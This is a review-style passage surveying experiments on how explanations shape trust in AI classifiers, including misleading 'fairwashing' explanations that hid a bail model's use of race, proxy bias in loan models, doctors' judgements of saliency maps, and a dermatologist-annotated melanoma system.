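*The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (Nourani, King and Ragan, 2020) compared people who could check a system's answers with people who could not. The 111 participants in the analysis reviewed 40 photographs of insects and other arthropods with labels from a simulated classifier, which was right on only 19. About half the participants had at least a year of university coursework in entomology, and the others were mostly computing students. The explanations pointed to the parts of each photograph that an entomologist had marked as the ones she would use to identify the animal, so they were sensible even when the label was wrong. Some participants saw all the correct labels first, and others saw all the wrong ones first.

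The order affected only the experienced group's trust. Those who saw the correct labels first began with high trust and lowered it as the errors appeared, while those who saw the errors first began with low trust and raised it only slightly. One person who saw the errors first wrote that the system "got much better towards the end, but by then I distrusted" its outputs. Novices trusted the system in either order and overestimated its accuracy.

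The experienced participants reacted more strongly than the others to the classifier's wrong answers, and sensible explanations did not prevent their loss of trust. Everyone saw sensible explanations, so the experiment can't show whether these caused the novices' overtrust or whether senseless explanations would reduce experts' trust more than novices'. Distrust was the right response to a classifier that was wrong more than half the time, but an accurate system could suffer the same lasting loss of trust if its few errors came first.

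### When people learn the right answers

In the experiment with cats and dogs, students who saw senseless boxes underestimated the system even though they could see evidence of how well it performed. Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2020), in *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity*, made the feedback explicit by showing people the correct answer after every question.

The researchers asked crowd workers 20 yes-or-no questions about cooking videos, such as whether someone cut an orange on a plate. A working video-recognition system supplied answers, and the researchers chose questions so that 16 of these were correct. The system's explanations marked the relevant parts of the video and listed the actions and objects it had detected. One group of about 40 people saw these explanations, another saw explanations taken from different questions, and a third saw only the answers. A fourth group answered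 the questions without AI.

This time the mismatched explanations had no detectable effect on people's estimates of the system's accuracy. But people who saw them agreed with the system less often than people who saw only its answers. They also made more errors than both that group and the people who had no AI.

The researchers attribute this to distrust, but the mismatched explanations may also have led people to watch the wrong part of the video. Someone who watched only the marked stretch and saw no orange would reasonably answer no, whether or not they trusted the system. That would also explain why this group worked faster than people who saw only the answers.

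Other experiments have tested whether a model's agreement with users still affects their reliance on it once they have information about its performance. *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) found that people who knew nothing about a model's accuracy relied on it more if it had agreed with them on questions they felt sure about. Once people learned its overall accuracy, their reliance depended mostly on that. *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms* (Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues, 2022) varied agreement on hard cases, where people were less sure of themselves, and found little effect on reliance. Agreement did make people more confident in their predictions, but only when they got no feedback. However, *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018), which studied advisers rather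 than explanations, reports that agreement still affected trust when people received objective feedback.

Feedback can also influence people more than explanations do. In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021), Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues ran two experiments in which a total of 1,511 people predicted whether couples who met at speed-dating events would go on a second date. Learning the real outcome after each prediction increased the weight people gave to the AI's advice by about 0.3 standard deviations, while explanations had no reliable effect. Feedback did not detectably change the effect of explanations. Feedback also made people more erratic. The share of predictions that moved away from the AI's advice rose from about 3 to 7 percent, and the share that overshot it rose from about 8 to 21 percent.

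Feedback probably corrects people's opinion of a model as a whole more than it helps them judge a particular answer. Someone who knows that a system answers 16 of 20 questions correctly can still take a senseless explanation as a sign that a particular answer is one of the four wrong ones. That inference would be reasonable if poor explanations tended to accompany wrong answers. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), most of the language-model answers whose explanations users found unhelpful were wrong, so distrusting those answers helped. In the cooking experiment, the researchers attached mismatched explanations to both right and wrong answers, so the explanations gave people no reason to doubt one answer more than another.

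## A bail model whose use of race was hidden from law students

In the experiments with cats and tweets, odd-looking reasons made people think less of systems that worked well. Someone who wants to sell or defend a model would instead show people reasons they like. To test how well this can work, Lakkaraju and Bastani built a model that law students would reject if they could read its rules. They then generated explanations that matched almost all of its outputs and asked the students whether they would deploy the model.

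### What the students wanted a bail model to use

In the United States, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant goes home or waits in jail for a trial that may be months away. The law allows release only if the judge believes that the defendant will not flee or commit another crime. A model can learn to make this prediction from past cases. Lakkaraju and Bastani had state court records on about 32,000 defendants released on bail, with 37 features for each, including age, race, current charge and home ownership. Defendants counted as "risky" if they had fled or committed a new crime.

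Of the 47 law students who took part, 16 said they knew the bail process in depth and the rest had some familiarity with it. Before building the model, the researchers showed the students the 37 features and asked which ones a model should use or leave out. The students clearly favored leaving out race and gender and using previous jailings and previous failures to appear in court. Lakkaraju and Bastani call the first pair prohibited features and the second pair desired features. They predicted that people would trust a model if its explanation included the desired features, omitted the prohibited ones and had high enough fidelity.

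They then built a model that used race, gender and neutral features, such as whether the defendant paid rent, but neither of the desired features. One of its rules classified Black men who did not pay rent as risky. The model correctly classified 83 percent of the defendants in a held-out test set.

The model consisted entirely of if-then rules like that one, which is unusual in research on models too complicated to read. The researchers chose this form so they could show some students the rules and learn what an informed person would think of them. They count an explanation as misleading if it leads people to a different verdict from the one they reach by reading the rules, so the standard for whether the model deserves trust is the students' own informed judgement.

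### How an explanation can omit race and still match the model

Lakkaraju and Bastani prove with a two-variable example that even perfect fidelity does not rule out a misleading explanation. Suppose each person has a desired feature x₁ and a prohibited feature x₂. The values of x₁ follow a bell curve centred on zero, and x₂ always equals x₁. The model B uses only the prohibited feature, and the explanation E mentions only the desired one:

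B(x₁, x₂) = 1 if x₂ ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise

E(x₁, x₂) = 1 if x₁ ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise

The two features are equal for everyone in the data, so the rules always agree and fidelity is 100 percent. The rules would differ only for someone with one feature above zero and the other below it.

The rules' agreement drops quickly when the correlation is imperfect. If two normally distributed features have a correlation of 0.95, the rules agree on only about 90 percent of people. An explanation of a real model usually has to combine several permitted features to agree with it more often.

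A second theorem covers these less tidy cases. It adds up three quantities, each a rate of disagreement between two sets of outputs:

- the error of the best ordinary explanation, which may mention any feature;
- twice the disagreement between the model and the closest substitute that obeys the students' wishes about features;
- the extra error from making an explanation of that substitute obey the same wishes.

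If the total is no more than the error users will tolerate, some explanation has both the features they want and enough fidelity to satisfy them. For example, errors of 1 percent, twice 1 percent and 0.5 percent add up to 3.5 percent, which satisfies users who tolerate 5 percent. The substitute's error counts twice because the proof goes from the model to the substitute and back, and each step can add that much disagreement.

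Lakkaraju and Bastani expect the condition to hold when the other features allow someone to reconstruct race and gender. It can also hold when race and gender seldom change the model's answer. High fidelity alone doesn't distinguish these cases. An explanation that omits race conceals much less in the second case.

To generate the explanations, the researchers adapted MUSE, an existing program that summarises a model as a short set of if-then rules. MUSE starts with a large pool of possible conditions and searches for the combination with the highest score. The score rewards fidelity and readability (few conditions and little overlap between rules, for example), and there are limits on length. Lakkaraju and Bastani removed every condition that mentioned a prohibited feature from the pool and added a bonus for desired features:

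score = readability + fidelity + λ × (number of desired features mentioned)

λ sets the size of the bonus, and the other terms have their own weights. Because fidelity still counts, the program searches for rules that imitate the model closely without naming race or gender. In one explanation, defendants facing a felony charge were risky if they had previously failed to appear in court and had at least one prior arrest, although the model had never used failures to appear.

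### Trust with race and gender visible or hidden

The main experiment included 41 of the students. Each saw either the model's own rules or one of three explanations, chosen at random, and then answered yes or no when asked if they would trust the model enough to deploy it. The researchers warned everyone that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. The table gives the share who said yes.

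| | Desired features absent | Desired features present |
|---|---|---|
| **Race and gender visible** | 9.1% (the model's own rules) | 10% (explanation with 98.9% fidelity) |
| **Race and gender hidden** | 70% (explanation with 97.3% fidelity) | 88% (explanation with 98.2% fidelity) |

Lakkaraju and Bastani emphasise the contrast between 9.1 and 88 percent, and report that the misleading explanation made students 9.8 times more likely to trust the model. But that explanation both hides race and gender and adds the desired features. The other two groups each saw only one of these changes. Adding the desired features barely changed trust when race and gender were visible, whereas 70 percent of students trusted the model when race and gender were hidden and neither desired feature was shown. Hiding race and gender therefore accounted for most of the increase in trust, and the reasons students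 wrote down also centred on whether those features appeared.

Lakkaraju and Bastani don't give the sizes of the groups, but the percentages fit 1 student of 11, 1 of 10, 7 of 10 and 8 of 9, a total of 40, one fewer than the 41 who took part. With groups this small, a gap at least as large as the one between 70 and 88 percent would appear by chance more than half the time. The experiment is weak evidence that showing people the features they want raises their trust. It is much stronger evidence that showing them features they object to lowers it, since only 2 of about 21 students trusted the model when race and gender were visible, compared with 15 of about 19 when they were hidden.

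The ratio of 9.8 depends on a single student who read the rules and said yes. If two of the students who read the rules had said yes, the ratio would have been 4.9, and if none had, it would have been undefined.

Race and gender also appeared or disappeared together, so the experiment can't show which mattered more. And a student might refuse to deploy a model that uses race because using race is morally wrong or possibly illegal, while believing the model's predictions are accurate.

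Nyarko, Goel and Sommers (2021), in *Breaking Taboos in Fair Machine Learning*, studied how firm such objections are. They asked a representative sample of 1,009 US adults about tools that predict the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. Among participants given no further information, 90 percent preferred a tool that ignored race and 65 percent preferred one that ignored gender. Others first read an argument that police arrest Black men for minor violations but let white men go. Three prior arrests would then be weaker evidence of danger for a Black man than for a white man, and a tool that ignored race would overestimate the Black man's risk. Participants who read this argument had, on average, no detectable preference for the race-blind tool. The effect was similar among 249 practising lawyers.

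Many people seem to object to the use of race partly because they expect it to harm Black defendants. But the argument also applies to the features the law students wanted. If biased policing distorts arrest records, it may also distort records of previous jailings, so a model that used only the desired features could still overestimate the risk posed by Black defendants. This doesn't excuse the bail model, since nobody designed its use of race to correct for biased policing. But even an accurate list of features would not have been enough for the students to judge the model's fairness.

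### When a college stands in for gender

In the bail study, the model used race and the explanation concealed it. But a model that never receives the prohibited feature can still discriminate through a proxy, and even a perfectly faithful explanation will then show only the proxy. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024) tested whether people notice this kind of discrimination.

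Their 350 participants predicted whether loan applicants would repay on time, with a model's prediction beside each profile. The original loan records did not include gender, so the researchers assigned it, making women less likely than men to have repaid. Some participants worked with a model that used gender directly. For others, the researchers replaced gender with the applicant's university, and some of the universities were women's colleges. In each set of ten applicants, the model predicted that three of the five men and two of the five women would repay. Some participants also saw a bar chart of how much each feature contributed to the prediction. The models were simple enough for the researchers to calculate these contributions directly.

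The table compares people who saw the charts with people who saw only the predictions.

| Effect of seeing explanations | Model used gender | Model used university |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of the model's fairness (1 to 5) | −0.89 | +0.11 (not significant) |
| Share of women predicted to repay | −13 points | −7 points |
| Women's predicted repayment rate divided by men's | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| Accuracy, relative to the model's | +4 points | +2 points |

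The charts exposed the bias when the feature was gender but not when it was the university. People who saw a negative bar next to a women's college sometimes justified it by saying, for example, that the applicant "didn't go to a good college".

More surprisingly, people made less equal predictions even when the charts had shown them that the model was unfair. Goyal and colleagues suggest that explanations may help people rationalise a biased prediction instead of challenging it. Part of the drop may come from the researchers counting "neutral" answers as agreement with the model. Someone who suspected bias but took no side therefore counted as accepting a prediction that a woman would pay late.

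Accuracy rose because the researchers had put the bias into the repayment records as well as the model. In those records, women repaid less often than men, so people who followed the biased model were right more often. A bank that measured only accuracy would conclude that the explanations had helped.

The charts had little effect on stated trust. With the gender model, the charts lowered people's agreement that the system worked well, but not their confidence in it or how safe they felt relying on it. With the university model, the charts lowered none of these ratings and made the system seem more predictable.

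After the first ten applicants, the researchers told everyone that the model's acceptance rate for women was about 65 percent of its rate for men, below the 80 percent threshold for evidence of adverse impact under US anti-discrimination law. Some people in the university groups also learned which colleges were associated with women. Among those who had charts, learning both facts lowered the fairness rating by 0.66 points, reduced confidence in the system, and raised the ratio of women's to men's predicted repayment by 0.16. But their predictions were no more equal than those of people who had seen neither charts nor disclosures, so the disclosures seem mainly to have undone the harm from the charts. The researchers could make these disclosures only because they knew about the bias and were willing to reveal it.

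### Later attempts to make biased models look trustworthy

None of the later experiments closest to the bail study is a direct replication, because they changed its method. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, used only true information. Their model predicted that Black men would fail the bar exam and that everyone else would pass. It was right 93.7 percent of the time, but predicting that everyone would pass would have been right 94.8 percent of the time.

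All 83 participants saw the model's predictions for eight candidates, along with profiles that listed each candidate's race, gender, grades and other details. One group saw little else, another also saw accuracy statistics, and a third saw those statistics plus charts of the candidate's scores and descriptions of similar candidates. The group with the most information agreed with the model on 82.6 percent of candidates, compared with 69.5 percent in the other groups. Its average score on a trust questionnaire was 25.3, compared with 16.8 for the group with the least information.

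Participants were never told that the model used grades. But the displays showed every feature in the data, and Correll and colleagues argue that this implied the model used them all. Someone who thinks grades should decide the matter could assume that they did. Nobody worked out the model's rule, and only three people came close. Even so, 12 of the 28 people who saw the least information noticed some problem with race or gender, more than in either of the other groups. No group learned which features the model used, so the experiment shows that irrelevant detail can raise trust, but not how much trust would have fallen if people had known those features.

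Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, automated the manipulation. They trained a small neural network to predict how people would respond to a recommendation and its explanation, then searched for explanations that would push people toward a chosen answer. In one task, people predicted whether defendants would reoffend within two years, and the researchers tried to make them say yes for Black defendants and no for white ones. The altered explanations still had to support the AI's actual recommendation, but the researchers created them without access to the AI model.

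The 92 people who saw altered explanations made less fair predictions than the 160 who saw explanations from LIME or SHAP, another common method for scoring features. Their rate of wrongly predicting reoffending differed more between Black and white defendants. Yet the groups did not differ detectably in how much they said they trusted the AI or how well they thought the explanations matched their own reasoning. The misleading explanations changed people's decisions, rather than what they said about trust as in the bail study. This effect would not have been detectable from a trust questionnaire. When Li and Yin used the same technique to steer people toward answers that were probably right, people became more accurate in three of four tasks.

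Clearer explanations can lower trust. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) ran a series of studies with 818 people who were not experts in machine learning, using biased models for tasks such as approving loans. People who understood a chart better saw more bias in the model and trusted it less. The studies measured trust by combining people's ratings of the model's accuracy with their willingness to let it make decisions for themselves and others. Making the model fairer raised trust by 0.44 standard deviations. Changing only the chart, so that people noticed less bias but understood the model about as well, raised it by 0.19. A company could therefore redesign the chart and gain some of the trust it would get from making the model fairer.

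### Finding a feature that the explanation leaves out

Lakkaraju and Bastani suggest letting people question a model instead of giving them one fixed explanation. A judge could ask MUSE how the model treats defendants of different races, and MUSE would produce separate rules for each group. They tried this with the six law students who had not taken part in the main experiment. Only one of the six trusted the model afterward, which is close to the result for the students who read the rules.

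With six people, though, the result is consistent with a true rate from under 1 to 64 percent. The students also had a tool that would answer questions about race, which someone trying to hide the use of race would not provide. They already regarded race and gender as prohibited, so they knew what to ask, whereas a person worried about gender would have less reason to ask the loan model about universities.

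Being able to ask questions can also make people too trusting. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) had 306 people assess loan applications, first alone and then with an AI's advice. Some could explore explanations on a dashboard, while others could ask a chatbot which features mattered most or what change would reverse the prediction. The chatbot led to somewhat more trust than the dashboard, but people using either tended to accept wrong advice, more so when the chatbot ran on a large language model. The researchers suspect that exploring the explanations made people think they understood the system better than they did. They didn't deliberately hide a bias in the AI, so their study doesn't show whether questions would have uncovered one.

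"Fairwashing" is researchers' term for using explanations to make an unfair model look fair. It can take very little effort. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) describes DICE, a tool that shows people what would have to change for them to get a different decision. Whoever runs it can choose which features may appear in the answer. If a bank excludes race, the tool will never show a rejected applicant that being white would have changed the result.

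An auditor can look for fairwashing by comparing an explanation's fidelity across groups. The misleading bail explanation with the desired features had 98.2 percent fidelity on a test set of about 8,000 defendants, so it was wrong about the model's output for roughly 140 of them. If most of those were Black, that would be a warning sign, but it wouldn't be visible in the overall figure. However, *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) points out that some difference between groups is inevitable with any imperfect explanation, and that no method eliminates fairwashing in general. It also describes models that treat real people unfairly but look harmless in LIME's explanations. This is possible because LIME tests a model on altered cases that often don't resemble any real person, and a model can treat those cases differently.

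Someone who can run the model can test it more directly by changing a defendant's race, leaving everything else the same and seeing whether the answer changes. With enough defendants, this test would expose the bail model however good its explanation looked. It would miss the bias in the loan model that used universities, because that model never received the applicant's gender. To find that bias, an auditor would have to compare the model's decisions for men and women rather than rely on the features in its explanation.

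## Doctors and students judging explanations that were accurate or merely familiar

The law students who saw the misleading bail explanations could not tell that the model used race. A vendor could publish a score beside each explanation showing how closely the explanation matches the model. Han and colleagues tested whether people would use such a score. They varied the score and explanation alignment separately, and compared the responses of 22 computer science students and 22 doctors.

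### The F-score and the three tasks

Han and colleagues' F-score measures fidelity on many slightly altered copies of one image, like those LIME makes. It is the share of copies on which the classifier and the explanation's simple model give the same output, or outputs that differ by less than a chosen amount. If that amount is 0.05, a copy counts as a match when the classifier gives a collapsed lung a probability of 0.80 and the simple model gives it 0.77. If 95 of 100 copies match, the F-score is 0.95. Han and colleagues treat a high F-score as proof of faithfulness, but an unfaithful explanation could also get a high score by using a proxy.

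The researchers drew the saliency maps in Adobe Illustrator instead of using a real classifier. Each map highlighted either the part of the image that determines the correct answer or a part that is clearly irrelevant. They gave each map an extreme F-score, such as 0.05 or 0.95, and told participants that every model was 97 percent accurate.

Each task had four images, one for each combination of map and score, and participants believed that each image came with a different model. They first classified the image themselves. Then they saw the explanation and rated the model from −2 (reject) to +2 (recommend). The tasks were:

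- telling pneumonia in one lobe of the lung, which shows as a white patch on an X-ray, from a collapsed lung (pneumothorax), which shows as a darker region. The researchers taught nobody how to do this.
- telling male monarch butterflies, which have black spots on their hindwings, from females. The researchers taught the students the difference but not the doctors.
- telling monarchs from viceroys, which have a horizontal line across their hindwings. The researchers taught both groups.

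Doctors and computer science students differ in age, training and familiarity with statistics, and any of these could make them respond differently to an X-ray model. The students were the experts at identifying the butterflies' sex. If they behaved on that task as the doctors did with X-rays, the difference on X-rays would more likely come from knowledge of the task.

### What moved the ratings

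The table shows how many points each change added to the average rating. A "right" map covers the relevant part of the image. Asterisks mark the results that Han and colleagues call statistically significant.

| Who judged what | Right map instead of wrong, high F-score | Right map instead of wrong, low F-score | High F-score instead of low, right map | High F-score instead of low, wrong map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
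| Doctors, X-rays | +1.81* | +1.11* | +0.82 | +0.11 |
| Students, butterfly sex (taught) | +1.50* | +1.05* | +0.50 | +0.05 |
| Students, X-rays | +0.23 | 0 | +0.32 | +0.09 |
| Doctors, butterfly sex (not taught) | −0.10 | +0.25 | +0.45 | +0.80* |

Among doctors looking at X-rays, a map in the right place raised trust by 1.81 points on a scale that spanned four points. It raised trust by 1.11 points even when the F-score was very low. The students they were compared with showed no significant response to either the map or the F-score.

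The taught students judged butterfly maps much as the doctors judged X-ray maps. For monarchs and viceroys, which everyone had learned to tell apart, a correct map added between 0.95 and 1.63 points, while a high F-score added at most 0.3. The pattern seems to come from knowing what to look for, and a few minutes of teaching was enough to produce it.

The doctors' comments fit their ratings. One wrote that seeing the heat map and knowing what was really there was "more important than any F value stats". The students' comments fit their ratings less well. One said they used the F-score for the lungs because "I didn't know whether what it highlighted was correct", yet the students' X-ray ratings barely changed with the F-score.

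### Which results hold up

Han and colleagues conclude that experts base their trust on explanation alignment and laypeople base theirs on faithfulness, but the evidence about laypeople is weak. The F-score could have affected people who lacked the relevant knowledge in four cases, but its effect was significant in only one, when doctors saw a wrong map on a butterfly. The students, who were the laypeople in the medical task, showed no significant effect.

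The paper's stated significance threshold of 0.0001 is probably a misprint. The researchers ran 36 tests and applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests to make even one false positive unlikely. That gives about 0.0014. The paper marks nine of the effects on individual ratings as significant, and all nine pass at 0.0014. Four of them fail at 0.0001, including the only layperson result (p = 0.00077) and the doctors' 1.11 points (p = 0.000245). The doctors' 1.81 points pass at either threshold.

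When the map was right, the doctors' response to the F-score was 0.82 points, and its p-value of 0.0026 was just above even the looser threshold. With so few doctors, this is weak evidence that they ignored the score.

The appendix gives the same two test statistics, 5.78 and 4.5, for the doctors' responses to the X-ray maps and for one of the groups judging monarchs and viceroys, although the average effects were different. One pair is probably a copying error. The 1.81-point effect would very likely be significant anyway, but the significance of the 1.11-point effect is less certain.

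The researchers report counting people as laypeople only if they had classified all four images incorrectly, which someone guessing between two answers would do one time in 16. But the students' average X-ray effects, given to two decimal places, are possible only if all 22 students were included, so nobody was excluded. It is hard to believe that all 22 got every X-ray wrong. More likely, the filter removed only people who got everything right, and the "laypeople" included some who knew a little or guessed well.

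The F-score was an awkward measure to give participants. They had only just learned what it meant, and in machine learning "F-score" already names a common measure of a classifier's accuracy, so some computer science students may have taken a high score to mean the classifier was accurate. A score of 0.05 is also strange. If the only outputs are "pneumonia" and "pneumothorax", a coin toss would match the classifier about half the time, so a simple model that matched it only 5 percent of the time would almost always be giving the opposite answer.

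People also don't see an F-score in ordinary use. The tweet experiment by Papenmeier and colleagues was more realistic in this respect, because it varied the explanations' fidelity without showing participants a score.

### Whether the doctors were biased

Han and colleagues call the doctors' reliance on familiar features a cognitive bias. One way to test that claim is to work out how someone who understood both pieces of information would respond.

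If the F-score is high, the map is good evidence of what the model uses, so a map in the right place is a reason to recommend the model and a map in the wrong place is a strong reason to reject it. If the F-score is very low, the map reveals little about the model, so its location should hardly matter, and a sensible reader would rely on the stated accuracy of 97 percent instead.

The doctors' effects were 1.81 points for accurate maps and 1.11 for inaccurate ones, so they discounted the inaccurate maps somewhat, but not nearly enough. The 1.11-point effect is the best evidence of bias in the experiment. The taught students made the same mistake, with an effect of 1.05 points.

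By the same reasoning, rejecting a model with a wrong map and a high F-score is not a bias. It is also unclear that laypeople who trust a high F-score "correctly focus on explanation faithfulness", as Han and colleagues put it. Someone who can't tell whether the map highlights the right area learns from a high score that the map describes the model, but not that the model is good. The one significant layperson result came from doctors who gave a butterfly model higher ratings when there was good evidence that it used the wrong part of the wing. They could not have known this, but their trust was still misplaced.

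Doctors also have reason to distrust a model for collapsed lungs that relies on the wrong part of the X-ray, even if its reported accuracy is high. The usual treatment is a tube that drains air from the chest, and the tube shows up on X-rays. A classifier can score well by finding tubes, but this mostly identifies patients whom a doctor has already diagnosed. *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs* (Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues, 2021) examined 3,062 X-rays from a Munich hospital and found that three-quarters of the patients with one collapsed lung had a tube, compared with 13 percent of those without a collapse.

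They measured performance by the AUROC, which is the probability that a classifier gives a higher score to a random patient with the condition than to a random patient without it (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). One algorithm trained on public data scored 0.767 when the patients with a collapsed lung had tubes and 0.601 when they did not. The researchers then trained another on images in which people had outlined every collapsed lung, so that it learned to locate the condition as well as detect it. It scored 0.892 with tubes and 0.831 without. Some of the improvement may have come from adding images from more hospitals.

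The size of the problem varies between models. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier classifier that scored 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. The gap was smaller in the paper's own test of MedCLIP, a model trained on medical images and reports, which scored 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without.

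So a doctor is right to care which part of an image a model relies on, but it is much less clear that a real saliency map can show this. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested two classifiers on X-rays from the hospital that supplied their training data and from sites in California and Hanoi. On images where radiologists had also marked each abnormality, the radiologists' points fell inside the reference outline 88.8 percent of the time. The strongest point of the saliency map did so 57.5 percent of the time for the better classifier and 38.1 percent for the weaker one. On the training hospital's images, the weaker classifier's map never peaked inside the marked area of a collapsed lung, even though that classifier's diagnoses were almost as good overall. The saliency method seems poorly suited to that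 type of network. A doctor who applied the rule from Han and colleagues' experiment to these maps would reject a decent classifier because of a poor explanation.

Plausible maps did little to identify right answers either. In Hanoi, 56.6 percent of the abnormalities that the first classifier reported were wrong. Keeping only the half with maps most concentrated on the chest reduced this to 50.3 percent, while keeping the half for which the classifier's confidence was highest reduced it to 42.1 percent. At the training hospital, selecting by the maps slightly increased the error rate. Concentration on the chest is a cruder test than a radiologist's judgement of whether a map covers the diseased part, and no radiologists judged the maps. These results also concern individual answers, whereas Han and colleagues asked about whole models. A map that highlights a chest tube could be a good reason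 not to buy a classifier, even if such maps don't reliably show whether its answer for a particular patient is right.

The doctors mistook a familiar explanation for an accurate one. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) tested that inference on image classifiers with a planted shortcut and found that how well an explanation matches human reasons does not show how accurately it describes the classifier. The reasons that language models write can also sound familiar without being accurate. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) found that only 19 percent of the symptoms and 32 percent of the anatomical terms that models cited in clinical cases had driven their answers.

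### When two explanations of one alert disagree

The doctors in Han and colleagues' study saw one explanation at a time. Different methods often give different explanations of the same output, and seeing them together makes it harder to overlook that an explanation may be inaccurate. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units about a case where the explanations differed. The tool they discussed predicts up to eight hours ahead whether a patient will set off the hospital's early-warning system.

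The clinicians looked at two patients whose predictions had been correct. For each patient, two explanation methods each produced a list of the three factors that had contributed most to the prediction. For the first patient, one list began with the vital sign that had triggered the alarm, and the other omitted it. For the second, both lists included the vital sign that had triggered the alarm but ranked it differently.

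The disagreement did not worry the clinicians much, provided the alert was accurate. Six of the 14 said that accurate predictions matter more for trust than accurate explanations. One senior nurse would "probably always take that seriously" if the tool raised an alert, even with a weak explanation. That is reasonable for this kind of tool, because clinicians respond to an alert by examining the patient, whatever the stated reason. One senior doctor was untroubled by the conflicting lists and would use the tool to decide whom to see first, but not to choose a drug or a dose.

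The clinicians did want an explanation that made sense to them. Twelve said that agreement with their own thinking builds trust, and one doctor preferred the second method's list because "it fits with my ground truth". But a list can fit the patient's condition without describing what the model used. The researchers' standard, the vital sign that triggered the alarm, has the same limitation.

People who build models choose in much the same way. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, showed 25 researchers and data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations for a prediction that a defendant would reoffend. Of the reasons participants gave for relying on one explanation over the other, 32 percent were that it matched their intuition better, and 33 percent were that its method was inherently better, for example because it was newer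 or had a sounder theory. Fourteen participants had met such conflicts in their own work, but only two of them suggested resolving them by measuring something like fidelity. Han and colleagues recommend teaching users to check faithfulness before they interpret an explanation, but few of these participants checked, even though they had far more technical training than most users will get.

Rahman and colleagues showed only correct predictions, so we can't tell from their interviews whether a sensible-looking explanation would have led the clinicians to believe a false alert. A small survey suggests it might. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) showed 28 doctors and five medical students correct and incorrect AI diagnoses of chest X-rays with eight kinds of explanation. Across all eight kinds, half of the participants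 trusted the incorrect diagnoses. The explanation they rated highest was a box around the abnormality with a written report, which resembles what a radiologist would produce, but 32 percent of the diagnoses they made with it were wrong.

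## Dermatologists and a melanoma system built to reason as they do

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) trained a model to use the features doctors use, rather than making an existing model's explanations look familiar to doctors. Their system distinguishes melanoma, which causes most skin-cancer deaths, from benign moles, and explains each diagnosis with signs that dermatologists already look for. The researchers measured how closely the system's features matched the ones each clinician had picked for the same lesion, and whether clinicians trusted the system more when the match was closer. The explanations came from a working model, whereas Han and colleagues used hand-drawn maps.

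### Training a network on dermatologists' reasons

The researchers began with a list of ten signs of melanoma, such as grey patterns or black dots near the edge of the lesion, and eight signs of a benign mole, such as a single pattern in a single colour. Fourteen dermatologists then reviewed 3,611 magnified photographs of lesions diagnosed by biopsy. They knew each diagnosis and explained it by choosing features from the list and outlining where each one appeared.

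A neural network learned from these annotations to predict the features instead of the diagnosis. If the system detects at least two signs of melanoma, it classifies the lesion as a melanoma, and otherwise as a mole. The researchers chose a threshold of two because it best balanced missed melanomas against false alarms. An established dermatologists' checklist works in a similar way.

A network could still learn to predict "grey patterns" from the wrong part of the photograph, such as a ruler beside the lesion. To discourage this, the researchers added a second penalty to the usual one for wrong predictions:

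total penalty = penalty for wrong features + 10 × (1 − average overlap)

The overlap compares the region that dermatologists outlined for a feature with a saliency map from Grad-CAM, which calculates which regions most influenced a network's output. The overlap is again the Sørensen-Dice coefficient, applied to pixels instead of lists. If the average overlap rises from 0.3 to 0.5, the second part of the penalty falls from 7 to 5. Training adjusts the network's settings to minimise the total penalty, so it favours settings that predict the right features from the regions dermatologists marked.

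The system derives its diagnosis from the predicted features by a fixed rule, so the features named in an explanation determine the diagnosis. LIME doesn't guarantee this. It is less certain that the network detects grey patterns by their grey colour. Naming the feature leaves the reader less to guess than a saliency map alone would, but the outline shown with the name still comes from a saliency map.

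The system's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on melanomas and its accuracy on moles, was 81 percent. The same kind of network trained without the annotations reached 80 percent. Chanda and colleagues say this refutes the common belief that a model has to give up accuracy to be understandable. However, both figures have a margin of error of more than five points, so the test could have missed a modest loss of accuracy. The researchers acknowledge that a system trained this way may not learn useful patterns that people have never noticed.

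The annotations changed what influenced the network. Its saliency maps were about 36 times as strong inside the lesion as outside it, compared with four times for the ordinary network. In an earlier version of the paper, under the same title, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2023) also report pasting pictures of rulers onto the photographs. The rulers changed the system's output less than the ordinary network's. But the researchers averaged the system's output over all its features before comparing, which could hide a large change in one feature.

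### Three rounds with the same lesions

The 116 clinicians who completed the study were 82 board-certified dermatologists, 33 dermatologists in training and a nurse who specialised in skin-cancer screening. Nearly all diagnosed the same set of lesions three times between July and December 2022, with at least two weeks between rounds. Each set had seven melanomas and seven moles, plus one repeated photograph. Nobody told the clinicians that they would see the same lesions again.

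- In the first round they had no AI. They diagnosed each lesion, chose the features that supported their diagnosis from the researchers' list, and outlined them.
- In the second round they also saw the system's diagnosis.
- In the third round they saw the diagnosis, the names of the features behind it and outlines of where the system had found them. The text distinguished "strong evidence" of a feature from "some evidence".

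In the second and third rounds, the clinicians also rated their trust in each of the system's decisions from 1 (none) to 10 (complete). They knew how often the system recognised melanomas and moles correctly.

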